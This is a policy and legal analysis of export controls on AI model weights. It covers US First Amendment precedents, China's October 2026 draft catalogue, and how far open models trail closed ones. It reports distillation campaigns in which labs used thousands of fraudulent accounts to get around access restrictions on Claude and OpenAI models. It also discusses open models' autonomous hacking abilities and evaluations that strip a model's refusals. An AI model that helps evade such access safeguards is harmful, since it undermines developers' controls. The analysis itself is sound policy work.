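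One of the two existing exceptions to the published exclusion also applies to encryption software. Software under the list entry 5D002, which covers much strong encryption, stays under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) after publication unless it meets the conditions in the bureau's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*. Anyone can now publish encryption source code without permission, and doing so also frees the matching object code from control. The publisher has to notify BIS only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography" (roughly, methods that no standards body has approved and nobody has published), and an email with the code's web address is enough. In the late 1990s, people needed a licence to post strong encryption code online.

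The other exception covers files for making guns. It applies to software or technology posted online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm or the frame or receiver at its core. The Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) confirms that anyone who wants to post such a file needs a licence first.

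BIS had not originally planned this exception. The State Department controlled gun files under its own arms rules, which treat unrestricted posting online as an export. In May 2018, the State and Commerce Departments proposed moving many non-military guns to BIS's list, under which anybody could have removed a gun file from control by posting it online. BIS added the exception after receiving nearly 3,000 comments on the proposal, many of them worried about 3D-printed guns. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) explained that the internet made the files too easy to spread and too hard to trace.

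Litigation delayed the exception until 26 May 2021. A federal judge had blocked the transfer of these files to BIS. An appeals court lifted the order without ruling on free speech, because it held that judges could not review the State Department's decision.

The gun exception is the closest model for a control on publishing weights. It covers files that a machine can use directly, and weights are much the same once someone loads them into the right software. BIS reasoned that limits on such "functional" files do not violate the First Amendment. But it kept the exception narrow. People can still print the same information in books and magazines, and Americans can pass the files to one another by hand or by post, because BIS has no authority over domestic transfers that involve no foreigner.

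A control on weights would have the same gap. If a developer had a way to check who its users were, it could offer downloads only to citizens and permanent residents, and any of them could then leak the file. The government would need another legal basis, probably a new act of Congress, to forbid publication at home as well.

### The encryption cases

Until late 1996, the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition, partly because it lets people hide their messages from American intelligence agencies. Three men who wanted to share source code, the form of a program that people write and read, sued the government.

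Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it. Officials told him he could export the book but would need a licence for a floppy disk containing the same code. A federal district judge in Washington ruled against Karn in March 1996. The judge assumed that the First Amendment covered the code, but found that the government was restricting it for what it did on a computer, not for any idea it expressed. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the controls.

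Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him share the source code or the academic paper describing his method, as Lawfare recounts. Bernstein won in the district court, which held that the code and the paper were speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before anyone hears it.

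While these cases were under way, President Clinton moved most encryption products to the Commerce Department's list. In the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), he based the control on what the software could do, not on any "informational value", and so directed officials not to treat the software as "technology". He also allowed them to refuse a licence even if comparable products were available abroad, and wrote that courts could not examine foreign availability without exposing secrets. The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, began the new controls with its rule *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996).

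Bernstein challenged the Commerce Department's version of the rules too. In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit appeals panel sided with him, two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. Reviews had no firm deadline, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. The panel stressed that it was not holding that all software is expressive. The dissenting judge thought that encryption code was mainly a tool for scrambling messages. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, which is therefore not binding.

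Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code but required a licence for the electronic version. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government could still regulate the code for what it does if the regulation passed a less demanding test than judges apply to censorship of ideas. The court didn't decide whether the encryption controls passed that test, and sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had changed in January.

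The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell strong encryption to most private customers abroad after a technical review. Source code that anyone could use without paying a royalty did not need the review. The person posting it only had to send the government a copy or the web address. Officials made this change partly to accommodate open-source development (Federal Register, 2000).

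The lawsuits faded after the government relaxed the controls. A judge dismissed Bernstein's case in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of enforcement. In 2011, BIS gave up jurisdiction over more kinds of public encryption software. In a passage that Visual Compliance quotes, BIS reasoned that anyone can download such software once it is public.

The Sixth Circuit held that source code is speech, and people often sum up these cases that way. But the controls ended because officials gave them up, and no appeals court gave a lasting answer on whether the government could require a licence before someone posted source code.

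### How far the comparison with weights goes

The reasoning of the encryption cases fits model weights poorly. The judges who protected source code did so because people use it to communicate with each other, and a programmer can learn Bernstein's method by reading his code. Nobody can read a trillion weights that way, since a training procedure set them and even specialists can work out only fragments of what they do.

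Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes this argument furthest. It contends that weights generally express nothing, so a law against transmitting dangerous weights would regulate what the weights do. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court upheld an order forbidding a hacker magazine to post a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but found that the order targeted its function.

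A work does not lose its protection just because it is hard to read, and the judges in the DVD case remarked that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel. Researchers also publish weights to share a result and let others examine it, which is closer to what Bernstein wanted to do. But an author composes a novel, whereas a developer chooses the data and the training method and then finds out what the model can do. A paper explaining how the developer trained the model has a much better claim to protection, and a control on weights should not cover it.

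The government slightly weakened its position in 2025 when it classed weights as "technology", which BIS's regulations define as a kind of information. Clinton had avoided that label for encryption software so that he could defend the control as a restriction on a working tool. BIS applied the label to gun files and still called them functional, so the label probably doesn't defeat the government's case. Still, a government planning to restrict publication would be wise to justify the control by what weights do.

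Developers could also argue that people use models to produce speech, whether or not the weights are themselves speech. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank TechFreedom, argues that the First Amendment protects the text a language model writes. The law professor Salib (2024) disagrees, because a chatbot can produce almost any statement, including many that neither its maker nor its user has thought of or endorsed. But Salib accepts that the First Amendment also limits how far the government may burden the tools people use to speak, though less strictly than it limits censorship. The Supreme Court has applied that principle to a tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The same principle would give people who write with open models some protection even if the weights express nothing.

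### What each side could argue

If judges treated a publication ban as a rule about a tool, they would probably apply the less demanding test that the Sixth Circuit chose for encryption code. The government would have to show that the ban served an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and that it restricted no more speech than necessary.

The government's case would be strongest for a model that can break into computer systems by itself. Preventing such attacks is an important interest, and the harm comes from what the model does. Lesser measures, such as suing those who misuse the model, would come too late. Judges also tend to defer to the government's predictions about national security. In January 2025, the Supreme Court used a test of this kind to uphold a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court accepted the government's worries about data collection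 even though much of the feared harm had not yet happened.

A model that explains how to make a pathogen is a harder case. The danger is that someone reads the answer and learns from it, so a developer could argue that the ban aims to suppress information. In 2010, the Supreme Court applied a stricter test to a law against helping terrorist groups because the challengers wanted to help by teaching. The government still won, so a ban on weights could also survive a stricter test. But officials would need better evidence that the model gives real help that people can't get elsewhere.

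The developer's best argument would rest on the law of prior restraint. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government warned of grave harm. The justices put a heavy burden on anyone who asks to block publication, and two of them would have required proof that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. A general fear that someone might misuse a model would fall well short of that standard.

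The government has occasionally met the burden. In March 1979, a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Six months later a newspaper published similar material, and the government dropped the case. A ban on publishing a model's weights could also become pointless if a foreign developer released an equally capable model.

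An essay in Just Security predicts that controls on open models will be porous and recommends deciding how to release each model according to its own risks. EFF, the digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, argues that keeping the best AI from the public threatens people's rights without making them safer. If restricting a particular model protected nobody, the legal case for the restriction would be weaker, as well as the policy case, because it would not serve an important interest.

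The outcome would depend heavily on how the government wrote the control. Judges would have good reason to uphold a refusal to license a single model if tests showed it had a dangerous ability that no open model has. A rule that barred every developer who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations from publishing its weights until officials were satisfied would look much more like the licensing system that Bernstein defeated.

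### Limits in sanctions law

The government might try to avoid export law by using the emergency economic powers behind most US sanctions. Congress limited those powers through the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using them to block trade in informational materials such as books, films and recordings. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this limit when they stopped the first Trump administration from restricting TikTok.

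Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the June 2026 order, argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, and the Harvard Law Review essay on the order calls the argument plausible enough to be made. The essay also notes that the sanctions rules exempt informational materials that already exist. A finished weights file may therefore fit the exemption better than an answer the model has not yet written. The government could reply that weights are a working tool, even though they come as a file, and that Congress withheld the exemption from some materials that export law already controlled for national security. Because the exemption might still cover weights, sanctions law would give the government no easy way around the free-speech problem.

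### What a workable licence would need

Nobody can be sure whether a court would treat weights as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections from the start, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sound advice for a government that wants its control to last. The protections would sacrifice some speed and flexibility unnecessarily if courts later decided that weights are not speech, but a government that leaves them out may lose the whole control if courts decide that weights are speech, possibly just as a developer is about to publish something dangerous.

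The Supreme Court has limited how officials may license speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, it held that a censor must decide quickly, that a court must be able to review a refusal promptly, and that the censor must prove the film is one the law can forbid. In 2002, the Court relaxed these requirements for permits that don't depend on what the speaker says, but it still required clear standards and effective court review. A licence for weights that met the 1965 requirements would satisfy either ruling.

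The developer must first be able to tell whether it needs a licence. A training compute threshold would make this clear, but compute is only a rough guide to danger, so it should decide only who has to submit a model for testing. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), Anthropic has proposed mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. Mishcon de Reya thinks regulators should consider capability and risk, not openness alone. The licence requirement would also have to cover modified versions of a controlled model, or a developer could fine-tune its model slightly and publish the result.

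The test result should then determine whether the developer may publish. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that safety reviews are ineffective unless the government can ban the models that fail. Developers would need a list of dangerous abilities and a pass mark for each. Some details may have to stay secret, but a developer can't design a model to meet a standard it has never seen, and a judge can't easily tell whether officials applied a secret standard evenly.

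Testers should remove the model's filters and train away its refusals, as an attacker would, before examining it. They should also compare it with the best open model, and officials should refuse a licence only if publication would add a serious danger. Clinton's 1996 order took the opposite approach by letting officials ignore comparable foreign products.

A deadline is harder to choose. The 30-day limit on early government access in the June 2026 executive order could be a starting point, but a month may be too short to find out what a model can do after determined fine-tuning. Officials can correct a wrongful refusal but not a wrongful approval, which is a reason to allow an extension if a judge agrees to it. It does not justify a review with no time limit, which was one of the faults the Ninth Circuit panel found in the encryption rules. Under *Freedman*, a deadline also needs a consequence,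 such as automatic permission if the government neither decides nor goes to court in time.

The right of appeal would require the biggest change to export law. If BIS refuses a licence, the company can appeal within the Commerce Department, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary law under which courts review federal agencies. The company could still bring a constitutional claim, at its own expense and probably over many months. A licensing system that followed *Freedman* would instead require the government to persuade a judge that the model is dangerous, in a closed hearing if the evidence is secret. Congress would probably have to create that procedure. It could also make each refusal expire after a few months unless officials showed that no open model had caught up.

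If the government refused permission to publish, the developer could still apply to share the weights with vetted researchers under security conditions, which would preserve some of the scientific value of publication. A court would also be more likely to accept a ban that left this option open.

### What export law can do after publication

A licence requirement is useless if a developer publishes before the government acts, or publishes in a country beyond its reach. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once the weights are public, but argues that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Khawam is a former State Department lawyer who now works on AI policy at the Law Reform Institute.

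The weights are no longer a chokepoint, because the people who download them don't need an American exporter. Some of those people still need other things that US law controls, such as advanced chips. But as with stolen weights, limits on chips would do little to stop someone from running a single copy.

Some users also need skilled help. Americans need a licence to knowingly help make biological weapons, even if they do so by fine-tuning a model that is free to all. This requirement does not cover a skilled helper abroad with no ties to the United States.

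Export law can also apply to what a model produces. A separate analysis in Just Security explains that the government controls weapons data based on its purpose, whether a person or a model wrote it. An American who used an open model to produce controlled missile designs would therefore need permission to send them abroad. But someone overseas can download the same model and generate the designs there, in which case only the model file crosses a border, and that file was already public.

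## What would China's draft control on frontier weights do?

China's draft would require developers to get a licence before moving a frontier model's weights out of the country. But it promises near-automatic licences to developers that publish their weights for everyone. If the government keeps that promise, the control will have little effect on most open-weight releases, though officials could later use the licensing procedure to block one.

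### Why Chinese developers matter

The European think tank CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* describes a market divided between closed American models and open Chinese ones, with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen leading the worldwide adoption of open weights. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Moonshot posted the full weights on 27 July. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

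An American ban on publishing weights would not directly bind Moonshot. The United States could claim jurisdiction over models trained on American chips, as it did in 2025 for closed weights, but it would struggle to stop a company in Beijing from uploading the weights. The Chinese government, by contrast, "certainly has the ability" to prevent such releases, by legal or other means, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*.

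In July 2026, it was unclear whether Beijing wanted to restrict access to China's frontier models. Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Nine days after the report, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", but also called for better measures against loss of control.

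### A draft catalogue and a duty to register

On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which contains two measures with different legal force.

One proposal would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) lists 23 of them under AI, covering large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), computing clusters and information processing. The others concern biomedicine and solar power. Of the 40, the ministries would ban the export of 14 and require a licence to export the other 26. They took public comments until 15 November, and the proposal has no legal force until they adopt a final version.

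The other measure requires companies to register before they export any technology on the draft list. It took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Each company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. The requirement also covers exports already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

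The company reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what expected price. The announcement does not say that the company must then wait for approval. Registration therefore gives officials information about exports, but no formal veto.

*No Escape: China's “AI Ban” Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), an article in the magazine South Wind Window, traces the attention to foreign control partly to Manus, a Chinese start-up that made a popular agent. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and in August Manus announced that it would remain independent. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that officials consulting the industry in July wanted to keep Western buyers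 from acquiring Chinese technology and promising start-ups.

Preventing foreign buyers from acquiring a Chinese AI company is a different aim from limiting who has a dangerous ability. A government with only the first aim could let the company give its model away, as long as the company and its engineers stayed Chinese.

The announcement is based on China's Foreign Trade Law and its rules on technology trade. China also has an Export Control Law for goods and technology with military uses. *AI Companies Going Overseas*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), describes the two systems as parallel and only partly overlapping. A developer that obtained a licence under the catalogue might therefore still have to check the Export Control Law.

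The ministries do not appear to have finalised the catalogue by early December 2026. If they have not, the registration duty still applies and the licence requirement does not.

### Which models would need a licence?

According to Rong, the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
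- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The draft's compute threshold is the same as the American diffusion rule's. In May 2025, the Chinese think tank CCID translated the main parts of that rule, hoping to help government departments (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The Commerce Ministry says it consulted international practice for its draft, so it may have taken the number from the United States.

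The parameter test mostly matters for models that use only a small share of their weights at a time. A model that uses all of its two trillion weights for every token reaches the compute threshold of 10^26 operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens of training, and developers often train on more than that. A model that has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 60 billion of them for each token would take 6 × (6 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or about 1.1 × 10^25, operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. That is roughly a ninth of the threshold, but the model would still need a licence because of its size.

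The top-ten test is meant to cover smaller, more efficient models that could avoid both numerical tests. Rong's example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. The American rule had no top-ten test.

A model's rank depends on who ranks it and which skills they test, since a model can lead in coding and trail in biology. It also depends on what competitors release. A model covered by the draft only because of its rank would no longer be controlled once ten better models existed, even if all ten were closed and it was still just as dangerous. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations would stay restricted however outdated it became, although the ministry promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue as the field advances.

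Two further provisions apply to models of any size, depending on their training data. Developers could not export a model to provide services if it was trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in China's data-security law. They would need a licence if it was trained on "important data", the next category down. Both provisions would protect state secrets and other sensitive information that a model might have absorbed, regardless of the model's capabilities.

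The draft would also ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Commerce cites the risk of attacks on infrastructure, defence and government systems, including attacks by non-state groups. These controls could greatly affect general-purpose models, because the most capable ones can write malicious code even if their developers didn't build them to do so. Officials could forbid the export of such a model altogether if they decided that its weights contain the banned technology, but the ban would not apply to frontier models if it covers only specialised tools.

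### What counts as an export?

Under the ministry's test, an export occurs when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would therefore count, though the developer could get an automatic licence if it used its own cloud there or if the risk was otherwise "relatively controllable". Letting foreigners use the model through an API, an app, a website or online business software would not be an export.

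The US Commerce Department's June 2026 order left this question unresolved. China's draft would control the movement of the model itself, which is where BIS's cloud opinions suggested drawing the line. Under that approach, a foreigner could have used Fable 5 unless officials invoked some other power.

The ministry also says that "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device is not an export of the model's technology, which is harder to reconcile with its test because the device then holds a set of weights. The ministry presumably means smaller versions of a model, but developers would need to know how much smaller. Lawyers who took part in the consultations have said that companies now want clearer operating guidance.

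Suppose a company in Shanghai has trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations and used no sensitive state data. It can sell API access to customers in Brazil without a licence. It needs a licence to copy the weights to its own servers in Brazil, though it can probably get one automatically. If a Brazilian cloud company wants its own copy, the Shanghai company has to make an ordinary application, which officials could refuse. The American rule would have treated a similar company in California in much the same way, but would have judged the recipient mainly by where its headquarters were.

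The Chinese draft names no countries, and the ministry says it targets none. But the ministry also promises more support for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed in 2025, so a recipient's country could still affect how easily a company gets permission.

### How the draft treats open weights

Much like American law, the draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Rong expects this exclusion to cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, although each meets at least one of the tests. It would not cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which also has more than two trillion parameters, because Baidu has kept its weights private.

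Future releases would fall under the control, but the ministry lists open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that will get "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures". It calls this approach *jí bào jí chū*, roughly "report it and it can go". The news outlet Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Export of 40 Technologies in AI, Biomedicine and Solar* (2026) also reports that past releases fall outside the control and that future ones can get automatic licences.

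Under the Chinese draft, publishing a restricted model's weights would count as an export and require a licence, whereas American law requires no permission to publish weights. A company might get its licence the same day, but it would still have to report the release and rely on officials to keep granting licences.

A developer might try to skip the application by posting its weights and then arguing that they are public. Accepting that argument would make the automatic licence pointless, so officials would probably treat the posting as an unlicensed export. They could then punish the company, but they could not recall weights that had already been posted.

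Automatic licensing would not apply to banned technology. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in the consultations, told the commentary account Yuyuan Tantian that companies may not export it at all. A developer that trained a model on core state data would therefore appear to have no lawful way to publish the weights worldwide. This part of the draft would go further than the 2025 American rule, which did not require anyone to keep a model closed.

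Like the American rule, the draft gives developers of other restricted models an odd incentive to publish the weights for everyone instead of giving one copy to a foreign company.

| | US rule of January 2025 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 training operations, or more if the best open model would take more to match | 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters or a global top-ten rank; separate tests for sensitive training data |
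| Open weights | Outside the control | Outside the control if already public; automatic licensing promised for new releases |
| Hosted access | No new restrictions | Not an export |
| Licensing | Licence needed for every destination, with an exception for organisations based in the US or 18 listed destinations | Licence needed for restricted technology, automatic in some cases; no export of banned technology |
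| Legal status | Never enforced; BIS removed the weights control in November 2026 | Catalogue apparently still a draft; registration in force since 16 October 2026 |

### Is the door open, or could the government close it?

Chinese officials and state media present the draft as a limited measure. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes experts who say the draft will not impede international exchange. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is China's “AI Ban” About?* (2026), from an account run by the state broadcaster, points out that the ministry explained what it would leave alone in more detail than what it would control.

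China also has strategic reasons to keep publishing. The Jamestown Foundation sees open weights partly as a hedge against American bans on exporting computing power. Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China once supplied to developing countries, because a free model gives Chinese companies a chance to sell the more expensive technology around it. Refusing to let developers publish would put those sales at risk.

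Other observers think Beijing is preparing to be more selective. Fedasiuk's *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) predicted two weeks before the draft that the country's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a sign that China may shift away from its long support for open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models now but "is making clear that it can".

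These views are compatible, because one is about what the government intends today and the other is about what it could do later. Even the state broadcaster says the system will help regulators identify and cut off transfers that might endanger national security.

The Chinese government already had informal ways to stop a release, but a private warning works only if officials know what a company is about to publish. Under a licence requirement, they would know beforehand and have a routine occasion to object. To start refusing licences, they might only have to withdraw automatic licensing from certain models, whereas BIS would have to amend its exclusion for published technology and then defend the change against free-speech claims. Chinese officials would not need to mount a similar defence, because Chinese courts don't strike down laws on constitutional grounds.

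If licences are easy to get in the first months, that is weak evidence about the long term, because a government that meant to block only exceptionally dangerous models would also approve ordinary releases. China's response to a model with a new and serious ability, such as reliable help with biological weapons, would be much stronger evidence of how it intends to use the power.

### What developers have done since

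Chinese companies continued to release open models. Yuyuan Tantian reported within a week of the announcement that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed both open-source releases and licensing deals abroad. This suggests that the ministry counts an open release as an export that companies must register, and that registration did not delay these two companies for long. The report comes from state media and does not name the models.

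Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and made its weights public on 4 November, while the draft was still open for comment. By 3 December, the model led the open-weight models on one index of AI progress, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A Chinese developer could still publish a strong model's weights nearly three weeks after the draft was announced, though this doesn't show how officials would apply the final catalogue.

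Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the public still received a model that was much better at hacking. The draft's entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities give developers a reason to filter their data in this way, but Moonshot may have had other reasons.

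Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reports in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). The draft's terms suggest that it was not the reason, despite the timing. They would make it easier for Alibaba to publish the weights than to give a foreign customer a private copy, and they would not restrict API sales. Alibaba also has the usual commercial reasons to keep a flagship closed, and Baidu withheld ERNIE 5.0's weights before the ministries announced anything. Officials could have discouraged Alibaba in private, as the July meetings show they had considered doing, but Alibaba's decision alone is not evidence that they did.

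## How long does a control on weights keep a capability scarce?

Even if a control on weights works as intended and the developer of the most capable model keeps its weights closed, the model's abilities will spread once another developer publishes an equally good model. Researchers have recently estimated this delay at two to ten months, depending on the skill and how they measure it. Distillation may already be shortening the delay, and anyone who steals the weights could get the abilities sooner.

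### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure an open model's lag by counting the days since a closed model first scored as well on the same set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. By that measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Several earlier flagships fell in between, with Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days, Kimi K3 at 95 and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

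By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had come out. The 64 days matter more for judging a control, because that is how long people could get this level of ability only from a closed model.

The lag varies too much to extrapolate with confidence. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that a developer would release a frontier open model on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open model scored 337 points on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368.

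Epoch AI averages over days instead of comparing individual releases. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. This is a lenient standard, because Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the test scores and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least five per cent of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average rose to six months.

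Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from a different kind of data, the length of the tasks that models can complete.

### Why the estimates differ

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind the frontier on public tests, which anyone can download, and eight to ten months behind on tests whose contents are secret. Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason for the difference is that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests.

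CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model similar overall to a closed model from six months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent on a public test of fixing software, against 87 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker on the private test than even the older Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding.

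The lag also depends on the skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated computer networks, where they had to plan and carry out a long attack by themselves. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. Combining both kinds of test, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

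GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Epoch AI based its October figure of a six-to-seven-month lag in cyber skills on that model, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The lag can be about as long for harmless skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

A sudden advance can make an average lag misleading. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber tests. AISI warned that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. When CAISI tested whether models could turn known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent. But about four months after Mythos Preview appeared, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which could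 also build complete attacks without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis, treats this as the moment when such abilities reached malicious users.

Most of these measurements start when a closed model becomes publicly available. Its developer may have had the capability for months before that, so the capability can be scarce for longer than the published lag. People outside the company can't use those months to prepare unless the developer shares the model with them or warns them.

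An open model can also be too large for most people to run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. That extra delay would stop few serious attackers, because they can rent bigger machines. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched.

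### Distillation

A developer can catch up faster by training on a closed model's answers. It can do this without obtaining the weights, through ordinary hosted access, which the 2025 US rule did not restrict.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, Just Security reports. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories of distillation attacks. It attributed the largest campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba and counted 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

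These numbers are small for a training run, though large for a customer account. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, all 151 million would total about 300 billion tokens, or one per cent of a run on 30 trillion. They could not have replaced the bulk of a model's training, but they would be more useful in the later stages, when a developer needs good examples of reasoning, coding and using software tools. Anthropic said the campaigns had sought these skills.

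In a joint advisory about these campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make the stronger claim that distillation is the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and makes development significantly faster and cheaper. But they infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and they don't estimate how much faster it makes development or how much capability the companies gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same criticism of the agencies' and Anthropic's disclosures.

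Some of the agencies' details also raise doubts. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until September 2025. They also say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is possible, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Data collected in that time might have improved a nearly finished model, but it is unlikely to explain most of what Kimi K3 can do.

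Sources also disagree about how closely a distilled model can match the original. A White House memorandum in April said that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. But a model can do well for many reasons, so its performance doesn't show how much distillation contributed.

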